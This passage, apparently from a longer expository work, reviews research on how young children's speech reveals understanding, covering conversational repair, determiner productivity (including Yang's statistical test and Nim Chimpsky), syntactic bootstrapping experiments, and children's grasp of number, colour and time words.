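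Children talking about the past have no visible scene to prompt them. Clark's diary describes an eighteen-month-old, D, after a ten-year-old's budgerigar had landed on D's head. D's mother asked whether D had seen Philip's bird and could tell the father about it. D said "head" three times. The mother then asked, "What landed on your head?" and D said "bird". The first reply is clumsier, but it is better evidence that D remembered the event and had a word for part of it, because nobody had mentioned a head before D did. The mother had already used the word "bird", so D could have been repeating it.

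These are single cases that researchers chose as illustrations. Bloom and colleagues did not measure how often the children's words matched what was happening around them, so the rates for contingent replies and for answers don't apply to this sign.

### Repairing misunderstandings

Children try to correct misunderstandings before they can talk. Golinkoff (1986), in *I beg your pardon?*, observed infants at lunch in their highchairs, where they often needed help to get what they wanted. Their mothers frequently failed to understand them at first. Golinkoff calls these exchanges negotiations, in which the infant signals, the mother fails to understand, the infant repairs the signal, and the two either reach an understanding or don't. The infants were more persistent and inventive than earlier research had led her to expect. An infant who keeps trying after getting the wrong thing evidently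 wanted something in particular and can tell that she hasn't got it. This means that by the time children begin to speak, they already treat messages as things that can fail, though it isn't evidence that the infants understand words, since they aren't using any.

Some later repairs require more understanding than others. In *How Repairs in Conversation Guide the Acquisition of Language*, Clark describes children as young as one correcting their own pronunciation, for example from "fa" to "fan". To do this, a child has to remember how the word sounds but doesn't need to know what it means. In *Conversational Repair and the Acquisition of Language* (2020), Clark distinguishes open requests, such as "Hm?", from restricted ones, such as "You hid what?" A child can deal with "Hm?" by repeating herself more loudly. To answer "You hid what?" she has to work out which part of her sentence the adult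 missed.

Children also ask for clarification. In *Repair in Children's Language Acquisition*, Feurstein, Arisci and colleagues compared recordings of children learning English, Russian, Indonesian and Chintang, a language of Nepal, between the ages of about two years and three years four months. When they pooled the languages, children's requests developed independently of adult speech, so the children were probably not just copying their parents. The exception was requests that reworded what the other person had said ("you saw a bird?"), which children made more often if adults did.

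Adults often check what a child means by putting it into their own words. When Abe, aged two years and four months, wanted someone to peel an orange, he said "Fix it". His mother asked, "You want me to peel it?" and he answered, "Uhhuh. Peel it." Clark calls this a side sequence, because the conversation pauses while the adult offers an interpretation and the child accepts or rejects it. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied five children learning English or French up to the age of four, whose recordings contained 7,792 errors. About 70% of the adults' rewordings were side sequences. In the rest, the adult used the usual form in a reply. For example, when D said "Don't fall me downstairs!", the father promised not to "drop" D, and D then said, "Don't drop me downstairs." D changed only the verb, which suggests that D took the father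 to be talking about the same thing in different words.

### An exchange about a band-aid

Clark reproduces an exchange, first published by the psychologist Catherine Snow in 1978, that shows how much can depend on a single turn. Meredith, aged eighteen months, is in the living room with an observer while her mother is in the kitchen. Meredith says "band-aid", and repeats it when the observer asks where her band-aid is and again when the observer asks whether she has one. A routine is enough to explain her replies so far, because she gives the same word to each question. The observer then asks whether she fell and hurt herself, but learns nothing more.

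When her mother comes back, Meredith says "band-aid" again. Her mother asks, "Who gave you the band-aid?" and Meredith says "nurse". She isn't imitating anyone, since nobody in the exchange had said "nurse". Her mother's prompting explains why Meredith names a person, but not why she names the nurse. Still, her mother may have asked the same question several times since the visit to the nurse, and Meredith may have learnt the answer as a routine, like the next line of a rhyme.

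Then the observer asks, "Where did she put it?" and Meredith says "arm", again her own word. A rehearsed answer is less likely here, because the observer doesn't know the story and Meredith has to connect "she" with the nurse and "it" with the band-aid. She may only have been saying words that go with band-aids, but a child who did that would give "nurse" and "arm" in the right order only half the time. The exchange therefore makes it more likely that Meredith understood the questions, though ruling out luck would take several more answers like these.

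### How much the adult contributes

If the recording had stopped before Meredith's mother returned, a listener would have thought that Meredith couldn't answer a "where" question. Clark attributes the difference to common ground, the knowledge that speakers share. Meredith's mother knew what had happened and could ask about it. In *Conversational partners and common ground*, Clark adds that some of the people a child talks to know more about her daily routines than others do. The same child may therefore seem to understand more with one adult than with another.

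Much of the sense in these conversations may therefore come from the adults. Liu and Fourtassi (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, observe that young children depend on caregivers to interpret and clarify what they mean. Psychologists call such help scaffolding when adults adjust it to what the child can already do. Agrawal and colleagues found that caregivers began the overwhelming majority of paired sequences, such as a question and its answer. When the child spoke first, the conversation often continued only because the caregiver followed up. Feurstein and colleagues describe a child who struggles to say something about "all foot". The mother asks, "both of your feet?" and the child says "yeah". The two appear to agree about the child's feet, but "yeah" is easy to say, and the child might have said it even if the mother had guessed wrong.

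So the best evidence comes from cases in which the adult guesses wrong. Chouinard and Clark report that children explicitly reject rewordings when the adult has misunderstood them. Suppose a girl says "ball sofa", her father asks, "You want to sit on the sofa?" and she says, "No! Ball!" and reaches under it. Her father's prompting can't explain her response, since he suggested a different meaning. A two-year-old who says "no" to everything would also reject his guess, so the evidence is stronger if she then accepts the right one, and if her reaching shows what she wanted independently of her words. A child who accepts correct interpretations and rejects incorrect ones must have had some meaning in mind to compare them with.

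Other findings also limit how much of children's conversation can be explained by what adults contribute. Clark reports that by two to two and a half, children start up to two-thirds of exchanges, so they choose many of the topics even if adults ask most of the questions. In Bloom and colleagues' recordings, the adult was more often a researcher than the mother, and only 4 of 24 comparisons between the two showed a significant difference in how the children replied. The researchers were familiar visitors by then, but they hadn't spent the whole day with the child. Fewer than 20% of the replies that built on an adult's sentence came when the adult had echoed something the child had just said.

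Children talk less informatively without an adult's help. Bloom and colleagues cite a study of twins aged 29 months who expanded on each other's remarks, mostly with fragments of songs and nursery rhymes. The smoothness of a conversation between a child and her mother is therefore weak evidence of what the child understands. Her own additions, such as "nurse", "arm" and "head", are better evidence, because the adult didn't supply them.

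### Exact meanings and narrow routines

Children who contribute a lot to a conversation may still have only a rough idea of what their words mean, and everyday conversation seldom reveals this. At three, Abe wanted a piece of string, and his father asked how long it was. "About long," he said, "it's about long." He seems to have known that the question was about length without knowing how people state one. When his mother asked whether the string was long enough to rope a steer, he said it would do for cows, which he planned to catch when he was as tall as his father. His replies are inventive and follow from what his parents said, but they don't show what he thought a steer was. Two months earlier, when his mother told him that a candle won't burn without a wick, he had concluded, "A wick is a candle." If he had said instead that he wanted to light the wick, nobody would have noticed the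 mistake.

Recordings also can't easily show how far a child could extend what she says. A girl who asks for "more milk" and "more juice" may be able to combine "more" with any suitable word (linguists call this productivity), or she may have learnt a few mealtime phrases. If "more sand" never appears in the transcript, she may be unable to say it, or she may have had no reason to. Researchers also don't know everything she has heard. Eight hours of recording every six weeks covers less than 2% of a toddler's waking time, so a sentence that looks new in the transcript may be one that her family says every evening. To find out whether she can extend a pattern, someone has to give her a word she can't have heard before and see what she does with it.

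## Evidence that young children's grammar is productive and carries meaning

Suppose a visitor hands a girl an unfamiliar snack and calls it "blicket". If she then asks for "more blicket", she must have built the phrase herself, because nobody has said it to her. A child's use of grammar when listening is also evidence of understanding. If she hears "The dog is chasing the cat" and picks the picture in which the dog is doing the chasing, she has used word order to work out who is doing what to whom, which is a large part of the sentence's meaning.

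Children take a year or more to get from single words to sentences like that one. The psychologist Roger Brown, in *A First Language* (1973), divided their progress into stages by the average length of what they say, counting both words and endings such as the "-s" in "dogs". In Stage I the average is between one and two, so a child mixes single words with short combinations. The average reaches 2.5 by the end of Stage II and 3 by the end of Stage III. Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*, studied twelve British children from about age two to age three, as their average rose from 1.78 to 2.62. Length is only a rough guide to grammar, because a child who has memorised "I don't know" gets credit for its length even if she couldn't say "I don't swim".

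### Invented words

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko published a test of children's grammar that used made-up words, so the children couldn't answer from memory. She showed them a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a "wug". Then she showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Most said "wugs". They did much worse with words like "gutch", which needs an extra syllable in the plural, although most could say "glasses". A child may therefore know a familiar plural before she can apply its pattern to new words.

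The children in Berko's study were between four and seven, and few people would suspect children of that age of speaking entirely by rote. The evidence for younger children is less consistent. *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech* (Meylan and Frank, 2017) describes an experiment in which Michael Tomasello and a colleague taught children between 20 and 26 months old invented names for objects. The children used the names in new sentences and with new endings, as if they belonged to a general class of object words. *Children's expressive and receptive knowledge of the English regular plural* (Meylan, Levy and Bergelson, 2025) reports conflicting results from earlier studies of plurals. Some found children forming new plurals before 24 months, but in others children used plurals inconsistently and showed a limited understanding of them up to 36 months.

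Children's mistakes, like invented words, can be evidence that their grammar is productive. Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024), in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, give the example "I eated that yesterday". Adults don't say "eated", so the child has probably added the usual past-tense ending herself. D's "Don't fall me downstairs!" is similar, since adults don't use "fall" to mean "make someone fall". Mistakes like these are possible only where the language has exceptions. Phrases such as "the dog" follow a pattern with hardly any exceptions, so a child who has memorised them sounds just like a child who builds them.

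### Learning grammar one verb at a time

Tomasello argued in 1992 that much of a two-year-old's grammar is tied to particular verbs. On his view, children can put new nouns into their sentences from early on, but they learn word order separately for each verb. For example, they know that the kicker comes before "kick" and the thing kicked comes after, but don't yet connect this with what they know about "push". He held that general categories such as subject and object emerge later, as children notice similarities among many verbs. Other researchers, including the psychologist Cynthia Fisher, think that children have general categories from the time they start combining words. If they are right, a child who has learnt to say "The boy is feeding the girl" can use the same structure with another verb straight away.

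In trace-back studies, Elena Lieven and colleagues looked for memorised material behind children's sentences. They recorded two-year-olds intensively, took the sentences from the end of the recordings, and searched the earlier recordings for the closest match to each. Many sentences were repeats, and many others needed only a small change, such as a new noun in a familiar frame. If a girl had already said "Where's my cup?" and "Where's my hat?", "Where's my sock?" would need one change.

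These results fit Tomasello's view, but a match means only that the child could have made the sentence that way. A girl who built "Where's my sock?" from general rules would produce the same match. Adults often repeat themselves too, so a high rate of matches means little without a similar count for adults. Putting "sock" into a frame she has used with "cup" and "hat" is also already productive in a limited way, because she has to treat the three as the same kind of word.

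Invented verbs provide a more direct test. *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension* (Donnelly and Kidd, 2021) explains that researchers teach a child a verb in one kind of sentence, such as "The ball is tamming", and then try to get her to say that somebody is tamming the ball. Two-year-olds seldom extend the verb in this way, and older children do so more readily. This seems to support Tomasello, but Fisher has replied that caution is sensible because many English verbs don't allow the change. We can say "The ball rolled" and "The girl rolled the ball", but we can't change "The ball fell" to "The girl fell the ball". A child who waits until she has heard a verb in the other kind of sentence avoids D's mistake.

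### Counting "a" and "the"

The most detailed argument about recitation concerns the determiners "a" and "the". Singular countable nouns can take either, so a child who combines them by a general rule should be able to say both "a dog" and "the dog". Yet in recordings of young children, only 20% to 40% of singular nouns appear with both. Some researchers took this as a sign that the children had memorised particular determiner-noun pairs.

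A low figure is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. A child who says a noun only once has no chance to use both determiners with it. Nouns also have preferences, since people say "the bathroom" more often than "a bathroom" but "a bath" more often than "the bath". Suppose that a child says a noun *n* times and each time, independently, gives it its favoured determiner with probability *p*. The probability that she uses the favoured determiner every time is *p*ⁿ, and the probability that she uses the other one every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that a recording contains both is therefore

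1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.75, this is 1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.375 for a noun she says twice, and about 0.76 for a noun she says five times. If she uses five nouns once, three nouns twice and two nouns five times in a recording, the expected number of nouns with both determiners is 3 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.76, or about 2.6 out of ten. This imaginary child can combine either determiner with every noun she knows, but her figure of about 26% is no higher than those of the real children.

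Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, developed this reasoning into a test. In real speech a few nouns are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern that linguists know as Zipf's law. The second most common noun occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. The law gives an estimate of *w*, the probability that a phrase in the sample contains a particular noun. Suppose that the sample has *s* phrases and that the speaker chooses "a" with probability *d*₁ and "the" with probability *d*₂, whatever the noun. Yang's formula for the probability that the noun appears with both can then be written as

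1 − (1 − *d*₁*w*)ˢ − (1 − *d*₂*w*)ˢ + (1 − *w*)ˢ

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that the noun never appears with "a" and that it never appears with "the". Both include the probability that the noun doesn't appear at all, so the last term adds that back once. The average over all the nouns is the share expected to appear with both determiners if the speaker combined determiners and nouns freely.

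Yang compared this expected share with the speech of six American children and with a large collection of published English prose. He also simulated a child who only repeats remembered phrases, by storing the determiner-noun pairs from 1.1 million remarks adults had made to children and reproducing them in proportion to how often they had occurred. He then applied the test to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose teachers had taught him about 125 signs of American Sign Language. Nim often combined signs, for instance putting "more" or "give" before "apple". The table gives some of the results. Each percentage is the share of nouns, or of signs in Nim's case, that appeared with both of the words in question.

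| Sample | Phrases | Different nouns or signs | Expected if combined freely | Observed | Memory simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six children, first 100 phrases each | 600 | 243 | 22.4% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| Eve, 18–27 months | 831 | 283 | 25.4% | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Nina, 23–47 months | 4,542 | 660 | 45.1% | 46.7% | 28.6% |
| Published prose | 20,650 | 4,664 | 26.5% | 25.2% | – |
| Nim, "more" or "give" first | 1,215 | 67 | 88.0% | 44.8% | – |

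The children's figures are close to what free combination predicts, while the memory simulation's predictions were too low for every sample of children's speech. Nina's figure is well above the professional writers' because the writers used many more rare nouns. Yang (2009) remarked in an earlier note that the measures behind the memorisation claim would classify even Einstein as a learner of fixed phrases.

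Nim's 44.8% is higher than most of the children's figures, but he used each sign about 18 times on average, so free combination would have produced a much higher figure. His figures were below the expected ones in all eight patterns Yang examined, by 6 to 43 percentage points. Some of the gap might come from what Nim wanted, since he may have had reasons to ask for more of some things and to ask to be given others. But the researchers who ran the project had already concluded from video recordings that he was largely imitating his teachers, and Yang's result agrees with that conclusion.

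Passing the test doesn't show that a child has the adult rule. Pine and colleagues point out that a child might have learnt two separate frames, "That's a ..." for naming things and "On the ..." for saying where they are. She would then use many of the same nouns with both determiners without noticing that "a" and "the" are the same kind of word. In reply to an earlier version of Yang's analysis, Pine and colleagues also objected that some of the recordings continued until the children were five. The first row of the table partly meets this objection, because the six children had each produced their first hundred phrases by between 20 and 32 months of age.

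Pine and colleagues compared children with their own caregivers. For each noun that a child used with "a" or "the", they drew the same number of examples at random from the caregiver's speech. While the children were using their first 50 nouns with a determiner, 34% of these nouns appeared with both "a" and "the" in the children's speech, compared with 49% in the caregiver samples. In another comparison, limited to nouns that the children used both early and later, the children's figure rose from 37% to 50%, while the caregivers' stayed at 51%. The children seem to have become more flexible with the same words.

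Even a matched comparison can't fully separate what a child can say from what she tends to talk about. If *p* in the simpler formula rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the probability of seeing both determiners in five uses drops from 0.76 to 0.41. A two-year-old who spends much of her day naming things ("a ball", "a car") could have preferences that strong and still know how to say "the ball" when she needs to.

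Meylan and Frank tried to measure productivity separately from what a child has heard. In their statistical model, a child has some probability of using "a" rather than "the" with each noun. Her probability for "ball" depends partly on how often she has heard each determiner with "ball" and partly on how she treats nouns in general. The more the general tendency counts, the more productive she is. They applied the model to 27 children, but the recordings of 16 had too little data to give a usable estimate. The most extensive recordings covered nearly 70% of one child's waking hours between 9 and 25 months. This child's productivity started low and rose quickly from about 24 months, the only increase that met the researchers' strictest standard. Some older children became less productive, perhaps because they had been applying the pattern too broadly, in phrases like "a sky".

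Alhama and colleagues recorded less speech from each child but studied far more children, filming 64 families for 90 minutes every four months. The children first used "a" or "the" at about 22 months, but they were about 30 months old before they used both determiners with each of at least two nouns. Part of this delay may come from how little younger children say. When the researchers cut the later recordings down to the number of determiners that the child had produced in an earlier one, only 20% of the shortened samples included at least two nouns used with both determiners. The children also said determiner-noun pairs that never occurred in their parents' recorded speech. They might have heard these pairs at other times, but a language model that Alhama and colleagues trained only on the parents' speech also predicted new pairs, so the pattern can be learned from such speech.

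The two sides disagree more about how soon and how widely children generalise than about whether they are only reciting. Pine and colleagues stress that most theories like Tomasello's allow for some productivity from very early on. A two-year-old may well have memorised a given phrase, but by two and a half, memorised phrases do not explain a typical child's speech as a whole very well.

### Sentence structure as a guide to meaning

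A person could learn to put "the" in front of nouns without knowing what any of them meant. Researchers have to test how children interpret sentences to find out whether they get any meaning from grammar.

Children can use sentence structure to learn what verbs mean, which psychologists call syntactic bootstrapping. *Hard Words* (Gleitman, 2005) observes that most people assume children learn words by pairing them with the world, for instance by hearing "cat" when a cat is present. This works less well for verbs. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* gives the example of "chase" and "flee", where an event that fits one verb usually fits the other. Verbs such as "think" don't name anything visible. "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is fleeing the dog" may describe the same scene, but a child who knows what the word order means can tell which animal's action each verb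 names. The same paper reports that language models also learn about verbs from sentence structure.

In *Children use syntax to learn verb meanings*, Naigles (1990) tested whether children with an average age of 25 months use sentence structure to work out what a new verb means. The children watched a duck do one action to a bunny while both animals did another action independently. Some heard "The duck is gorping the bunny", and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping". Naigles then showed the two actions separately and asked the children to find gorping. Those who had heard the first sentence looked longer at the duck acting on the bunny, and the others did not. Both sentences mention the same two animals in the same order, so the children must have noticed something about how the words fitted together.

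The children could have done this without knowing which animal was acting on which. Gertner, Fisher and Eisengart (2006), in *Learning Words and Rules*, tested that knowledge in four experiments with children aged 21 and 25 months. In a typical trial, a child saw two videos side by side. In one, a boy did something unfamiliar to a girl, and in the other, the girl did something unfamiliar to the boy. The child then heard a sentence such as "The boy is gorping the girl!" Looking for a boy wouldn't help, because both videos showed one, and nobody could have taught the child what "gorping" was. In all four experiments, the children looked at the matching video more than chance, and did so within the first two seconds of the first trial. Children of 21 months say very few verbs, so it is hard to see how they could have built up this knowledge from many verbs they already used.

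Dittmar and colleagues suspected that the children had learnt the answer during the experiment. Before the test, the children had watched the same boy and girl perform familiar actions while hearing sentences such as "The boy is washing the girl". From this practice, they might have learnt that a sentence starting with "the boy" went with the video in which the boy does something. Dittmar and colleagues tested German 21-month-olds with and without such practice sentences. Children without the practice looked at the matching video at chance levels, while those with it looked more at that video only in the last two seconds of the second and final trial.

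Later results are mixed. Donnelly and Kidd describe work by Rose Scott and colleagues in which 21-month-olds succeeded without any practice, though with different actions, such as a ball jumping over a flower. *Abstract knowledge of word order by 19 months* reports that French-learning 19-month-olds succeeded. But when Donnelly and Kidd tested 92 Australian two-year-olds without helpful practice sentences, the children spent 51% of their looking time on the matching video. That result was about 30 times more likely if the children were looking at random than if they tended to spend roughly 60% of it there, as in the original experiments.

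These two-year-olds were not slow to talk. Their parents reported that they said about 350 words on average, 55 of them verbs. The task may be a poor measure of what an individual child knows. If its two trials measured a stable ability, children who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but they tended to do slightly worse. Experiments of this kind also tend to be small. Cao and Lewis's *Syntactic bootstrapping* collects results from 60 experiments with 832 participants, or about fourteen per experiment, so some conflicting results are likely by chance alone. Together, the experiments make it probable that many children can use word order with an unfamiliar verb by about their second birthday, but this knowledge seems fragile.

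Success in the task doesn't necessarily require much grammar either. A child could pass by assuming that the one named first does the action. This rule would fail for "The cat is being chased by the dog", where the cat is named first but the dog does the chasing. But even this crude rule connects word order with roles in an event, which merely echoing her father's speech would not do. A child who follows it therefore already has part of what she needs to understand a sentence.

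### What grammar leaves open

A toddler who picks the right video has worked out that gorping is something one person can do to another, and that the boy did it. She can't tell from the sentence whether gorping is pushing, spinning or tickling, so she has to watch what the boy does. Fisher, Gertner and colleagues (2010) argue in *Syntactic bootstrapping* that toddlers keep track of the kinds of sentence a verb appears in before they know anything about its meaning. If so, a child might know how to build a sentence around a verb while knowing almost nothing about what it means.

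The same is true of familiar words in fluent speech. When Abe concluded that "A wick is a candle", he put both determiners in the right place and chose the right form of the verb. He had probably never heard the sentence before, so he is unlikely to have been reciting it, and it is good evidence that he knew how to say in English that one thing is a kind of another. But it is hardly any evidence that he knew what a wick was, because a child who did know could have used the same grammar to say "A wick is a string".

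## Experiments on which words children understand

Abe's mother found out that he didn't know what a wick was because he happened to say, "A wick is a candle." Experimenters can instead say a word to a child and see which picture she looks at, how many toys she hands over or where she puts a sticker. Their results show that children understand the names of many everyday things well before they say them. But children often say words for numbers, colours and times before they know what adults mean by them, sometimes for months or years.

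### Names that infants understand before they can talk

Babies can't answer questions, but they tend to look at things when they hear their names. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, showed infants sets of pictures while a parent named one picture in each set. The infants looked more at the named pictures, although most researchers had thought that children began to understand words later, between 9 and 15 months. The words they knew included "yogurt", "hair" and "bottle", according to Penn Current's *Penn study finds infants know more than you think* (2012). To avoid giving the answer away, parents repeated sentences they heard through headphones and wore visors so that only the babies could see the screen, according to Science News' *Babies catch words early*.

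The effect in these experiments can be small. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports that infants' odds of looking at one picture instead of the other were 1.28 times as high after they heard it named as before. An infant who had looked equally at the two pictures would then spend about 56% of her looking time on the named one. Researchers can detect such a difference by averaging over many infants and words, but a parent who says "bottle" and sees her baby glance at one learns very little about whether the baby understands the word.

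Not every team has found the effect in young infants. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, repeated their test with pairs of video clips and 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months. Infants of six to nine months again succeeded, and performance improved sharply at around 14 months. But Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, found no overall preference for the named picture among 42 infants aged 6 to 14 months who were learning German. An unfamiliar man named the pictures, which may have made the task harder. The infants did better when one of the two words was more common than the other, and *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* reports that infants of six to nine months succeeded only when the words differed in this way. An infant might pass these trials just by connecting familiar-sounding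 words with familiar things. Some infants of six to nine months probably understand a few words, but the evidence is much firmer for children past their first birthday.

A baby who looks at her own ball when she hears "ball" might have learnt the word as a name for that one toy. Zhu, Amatuni and colleagues (2025), in *Experience Shapes Early Noun Comprehension from 8-18 Months*, tested this by following 44 infants for a year. They chose half of the words for each session from recordings of the infant's home, and some of the pictures showed the infant's own things. The infants did no better with these pictures than with ordinary ones, so they had apparently learnt the words as names for kinds of things. Another 247 infants then took the same tests, each designed around another infant's home. They did worse than the first group, particularly with pictures of the other family's things, so infants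 can apply a word to new examples, but not equally well to all of them.

### Words understood and words said

Zhu and colleagues could test only 16 words in a session. To cover more, researchers give parents a long list and ask which words their child understands and which she says. Between 8 and 18 months, the parents of the 247 comparison infants reported that their children understood about 38 more words for every two months of age, but said only 11 more. Other languages show a similar gap. *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* reports that 12 infants aged 13 to 16 months understood 42 words on average and said 9. The infants varied widely, and one understood only 2 words while another understood 88.

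Children's early speech also gives a skewed picture of the kinds of words they understand. Alcock (2017), in *Production Is Only Half the Story*, interviewed the parents of 208 infants in coastal Kenya who were learning Kiswahili or Kigiriama. In each language, verbs made up only one of the fifty or so words that the most infants said, but 12 or 13 of the fifty that the most infants understood. One possible reason is that parents tend to ask small children to carry out actions but to say the names of things. A child who has often heard "come" and "give" may understand both words but have had little reason to say them.

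Parents can misjudge what their children understand. A boy who runs to the bathroom when his father says "bath" may be responding to the sound of the taps. Among the comparison infants, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 (1 would be perfect agreement) between the number of words parents thought their child understood and the child's performance in the looking test. *Gazing Into Language Development* reports even less consistent results. Children who did well in one looking test at 18 months tended to say more words at that age, but their parents had reported that they understood fewer words at 10 months.

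Neither method is therefore a good guide to an individual child, but on average children understand many more words than they say. This supports the first inference, from speech to understanding, for the names of everyday things. If children usually understand "ball" for some time before they say it, most children who say it will have some idea what it means.

### Counting without knowing how many

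Number words are an exception. If a three-year-old can count to ten without a mistake, researchers can find out what the words mean to her with a test called Give-N. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a researcher holds up a toy bear and asks the child to feed it from a pile of ten plastic fish.

The researcher asks for one fish, and the girl puts one on a plate. She also gives the right number when the researcher asks for two and then three. When the researcher asks for four, she grabs a handful of six. The researcher asks, "Is that four fish?" and she says yes. (If she had said no, she could have changed the number once.) After a mistake, the researcher asks for the next smaller number, which is three, and the girl gives three correctly. Then the researcher asks for four again, and she grabs another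 handful. She has now succeeded twice with three and failed twice with four, so the test ends and the researcher classifies her as a "three-knower", which nobody could have guessed from listening to her count.

Children learn these meanings in the same order, though at different speeds. *Measuring Emerging Number Knowledge in Toddlers* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual timetable for children learning English. They learn what "one" means at about two and a half, "two" four or five months later, and "three" several months after that. At three or four, they grasp the cardinal principle, that the last number reached in counting a set is the number of things in it. A child who understands this can use counting to give the bear seven fish, even if nobody has taught her what seven things look like. Before then, a child may count correctly without using the result. The 2026 paper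 gives the example of Emma, who is two and a half. She counts her three crackers, but when her father asks how many she has, she replies "one, two, three", and when he asks for two, she hands him all three.

Even so, children seem to recognise that counting has something to do with quantity a year or more before they know what any number word means. Infants of 14 to 18 months usually lose track of hidden objects if there are more than three, but earlier experiments found that they do better if someone counts the objects aloud before hiding them.

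A child who fails Give-N at "four" may also know more about the word than that failure suggests. Silver and colleagues tested this with 143 children, whose average age was three years nine months. They showed each child two pictures at a time, asked questions such as "Which has four ladybugs?", and compared her answers with her Give-N level. A child who guessed would be right half the time.

| Numbers in the two pictures | Correct answers |
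|---|---|
| At least one within the child's Give-N level | 88% |
| Both above her level, the smaller by one or two | 57% |
| Both above her level, the smaller by three or more | 51% |

The children scored 88% partly by elimination. A two-knower who sees two fish beside four fish and hears "four" can rule out the two fish, because she knows they are "two" and assumes "four" means something else. She can't do this if both numbers are above her level, so the 57% is better evidence that children know something about the next one or two numbers, though it is only slightly better than guessing. Children showed no sign of knowing anything about numbers further above their level. In the 2021 experiment with 100 younger children, Silver and colleagues found some knowledge of higher numbers among two-knowers but none among one-knowers.

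Children also scored better in the pointing test when one picture had two or three times as many objects as the other than when the numbers were close, such as 12 and 15. We would expect this if they were matching some number words to rough amounts. A child's Give-N level correlated more strongly with her score (0.53) than how high she could count did (0.35). Parents can therefore learn more about what a child means by "four" by asking her for four spoons than by listening to her count.

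### Red things and things called "red"

Two-year-olds often use the wrong colour word, for instance by calling an orange fish "red". Many psychologists thought that such children hadn't yet realised that "red" describes a colour, but Wagner, Dobkins and Barner (2012) argued in *Color word learning is a gradual inductive process* that the mistakes were too orderly for that explanation. They analysed the answers of 98 children aged 22 to 61 months, who each named 11 colours twice, once on a set of fish and once on squares in a book.

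When children misused a colour word, such as by calling the orange fish "red", they also used it correctly for both the fish and the square of its own colour in 76% of cases. The figure was 72% even among the eight children who didn't use a single colour word exactly as adults do. The children's mistakes also tended to involve similar colours. If they had used colour words haphazardly, the average figure for correct use, over all the children and all the words they misused, would have been 5%. The researchers estimated this chance figure from how often each child used each word. For example, if 6 of a girl's 22 answers were "red", the probability that she would happen to say it for both the red fish and the red square would be (6/22)², or about 7%.

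So these children knew that "red" was the word for red things but didn't know exactly which colors it covered. They can't learn this by looking at red things, because the boundaries between color words differ across languages. An English-speaking child has to learn that adults call some things she would call red "orange" or "pink".

Children may make some of these mistakes because they lack the right word. A girl who calls an orange fish "red" may know that it isn't red but have no closer word. Wagner and colleagues rejected this explanation after a second experiment, which tested comprehension, but later results suggest that it is partly right. *Slow mapping in color word acquisition across languages* (2025) describes the same tests with 29 Japanese children of about three. Japanese has a separate common word, *mizuiro*, for sky blue. When these children misused a word, they had also used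 it correctly for its own colour in 78% of cases, almost the same as for English-speaking children. When they named colours, 66% of their mistakes involved a similar colour, compared with 31% expected by chance. When they only had to hand over a fish of a colour they were told, 36% of their mistakes did, compared with 27% expected by chance. It seems that some children's colour words cover too many colours, but that children also stretch words to fill gaps in their vocabulary.

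On average, the Japanese children said about nine of the 11 colour words that the researchers counted, but used and understood only about six as adults do. Counting the colour words in their speech would have overestimated how many they had mastered by nearly half.

### Minutes and hours

Duration words such as "minute" and "hour" can't be taught by pointing, as words for colors and small numbers can. Tillman and Barner (2013), in *Learning the language of time*, tested what children understand of these words before they learn the definitions at school. They told 89 children short stories about two toy figures. In one, Farmer Brown jumped for a minute and Captain Blue jumped for an hour, and the child had to say who jumped more. Other stories compared words from "second" to "year". Three-year-olds were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Four-year-olds scored 57%, five-year-olds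 67% and six-year-olds 81%.

Guessing makes these scores look more impressive than they are. Suppose that children always answer correctly when they know which time is longer and guess when they don't. If *k* is the share of questions to which they know the answer, the expected share of correct answers is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

and therefore *k* = 2*p* − 1. On this assumption, four-year-olds knew the answer to about 14% of the questions and six-year-olds to 62%. The averages don't show whether each four-year-old knew a few of the comparisons or a few four-year-olds knew most of them.

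Tillman and Barner distinguish three things that a child might know about "minute" and "hour". She might know only that both are words for amounts of time. That would be enough for her to answer "How long does lunch take?" with an amount of time, such as "two hours". Earlier research had found that preschoolers give this kind of answer much more often than an accurate one. She might also know that an hour is longer than a minute. She could work this out without timing anything, for example from hearing that the family is leaving in an hour, so she has only ten minutes to finish her lunch. Or she might know roughly how much longer an hour is.

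To test for this last kind of knowledge, the researchers asked other children to compare, for example, nine minutes of jumping with six hours. Knowing only that hours are longer than minutes isn't enough to answer, because nine is more than six. They also asked children to mark lengths of time on a line whose ends stood for the blink of an eye and the time from waking up to going to bed. Tillman and Barner concluded that children learn early which words mean longer times, but at first know little or nothing about how much longer. Many didn't learn this until they knew the definitions, such as that an hour is sixty minutes.

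Earlier research cited by Tillman and Barner found that over 80% of children use words such as "minute" and "hour" by the age of five, but only 22% of five-year-olds use "hour" appropriately. A five-year-old who says she played for an hour may well have played for ten minutes.

### Yesterday and tomorrow

"Yesterday" is harder still in one respect, because it refers to a different day each day. Steele, Bánki and colleagues (2025), in *Today, Tomorrow, and Overmorrow*, divide what a child has to learn about such words into three parts: direction (past or future), order among other time words, and distance from today. Earlier research had found that English-speaking children know the direction and order at about four but the exact distance only at about seven.

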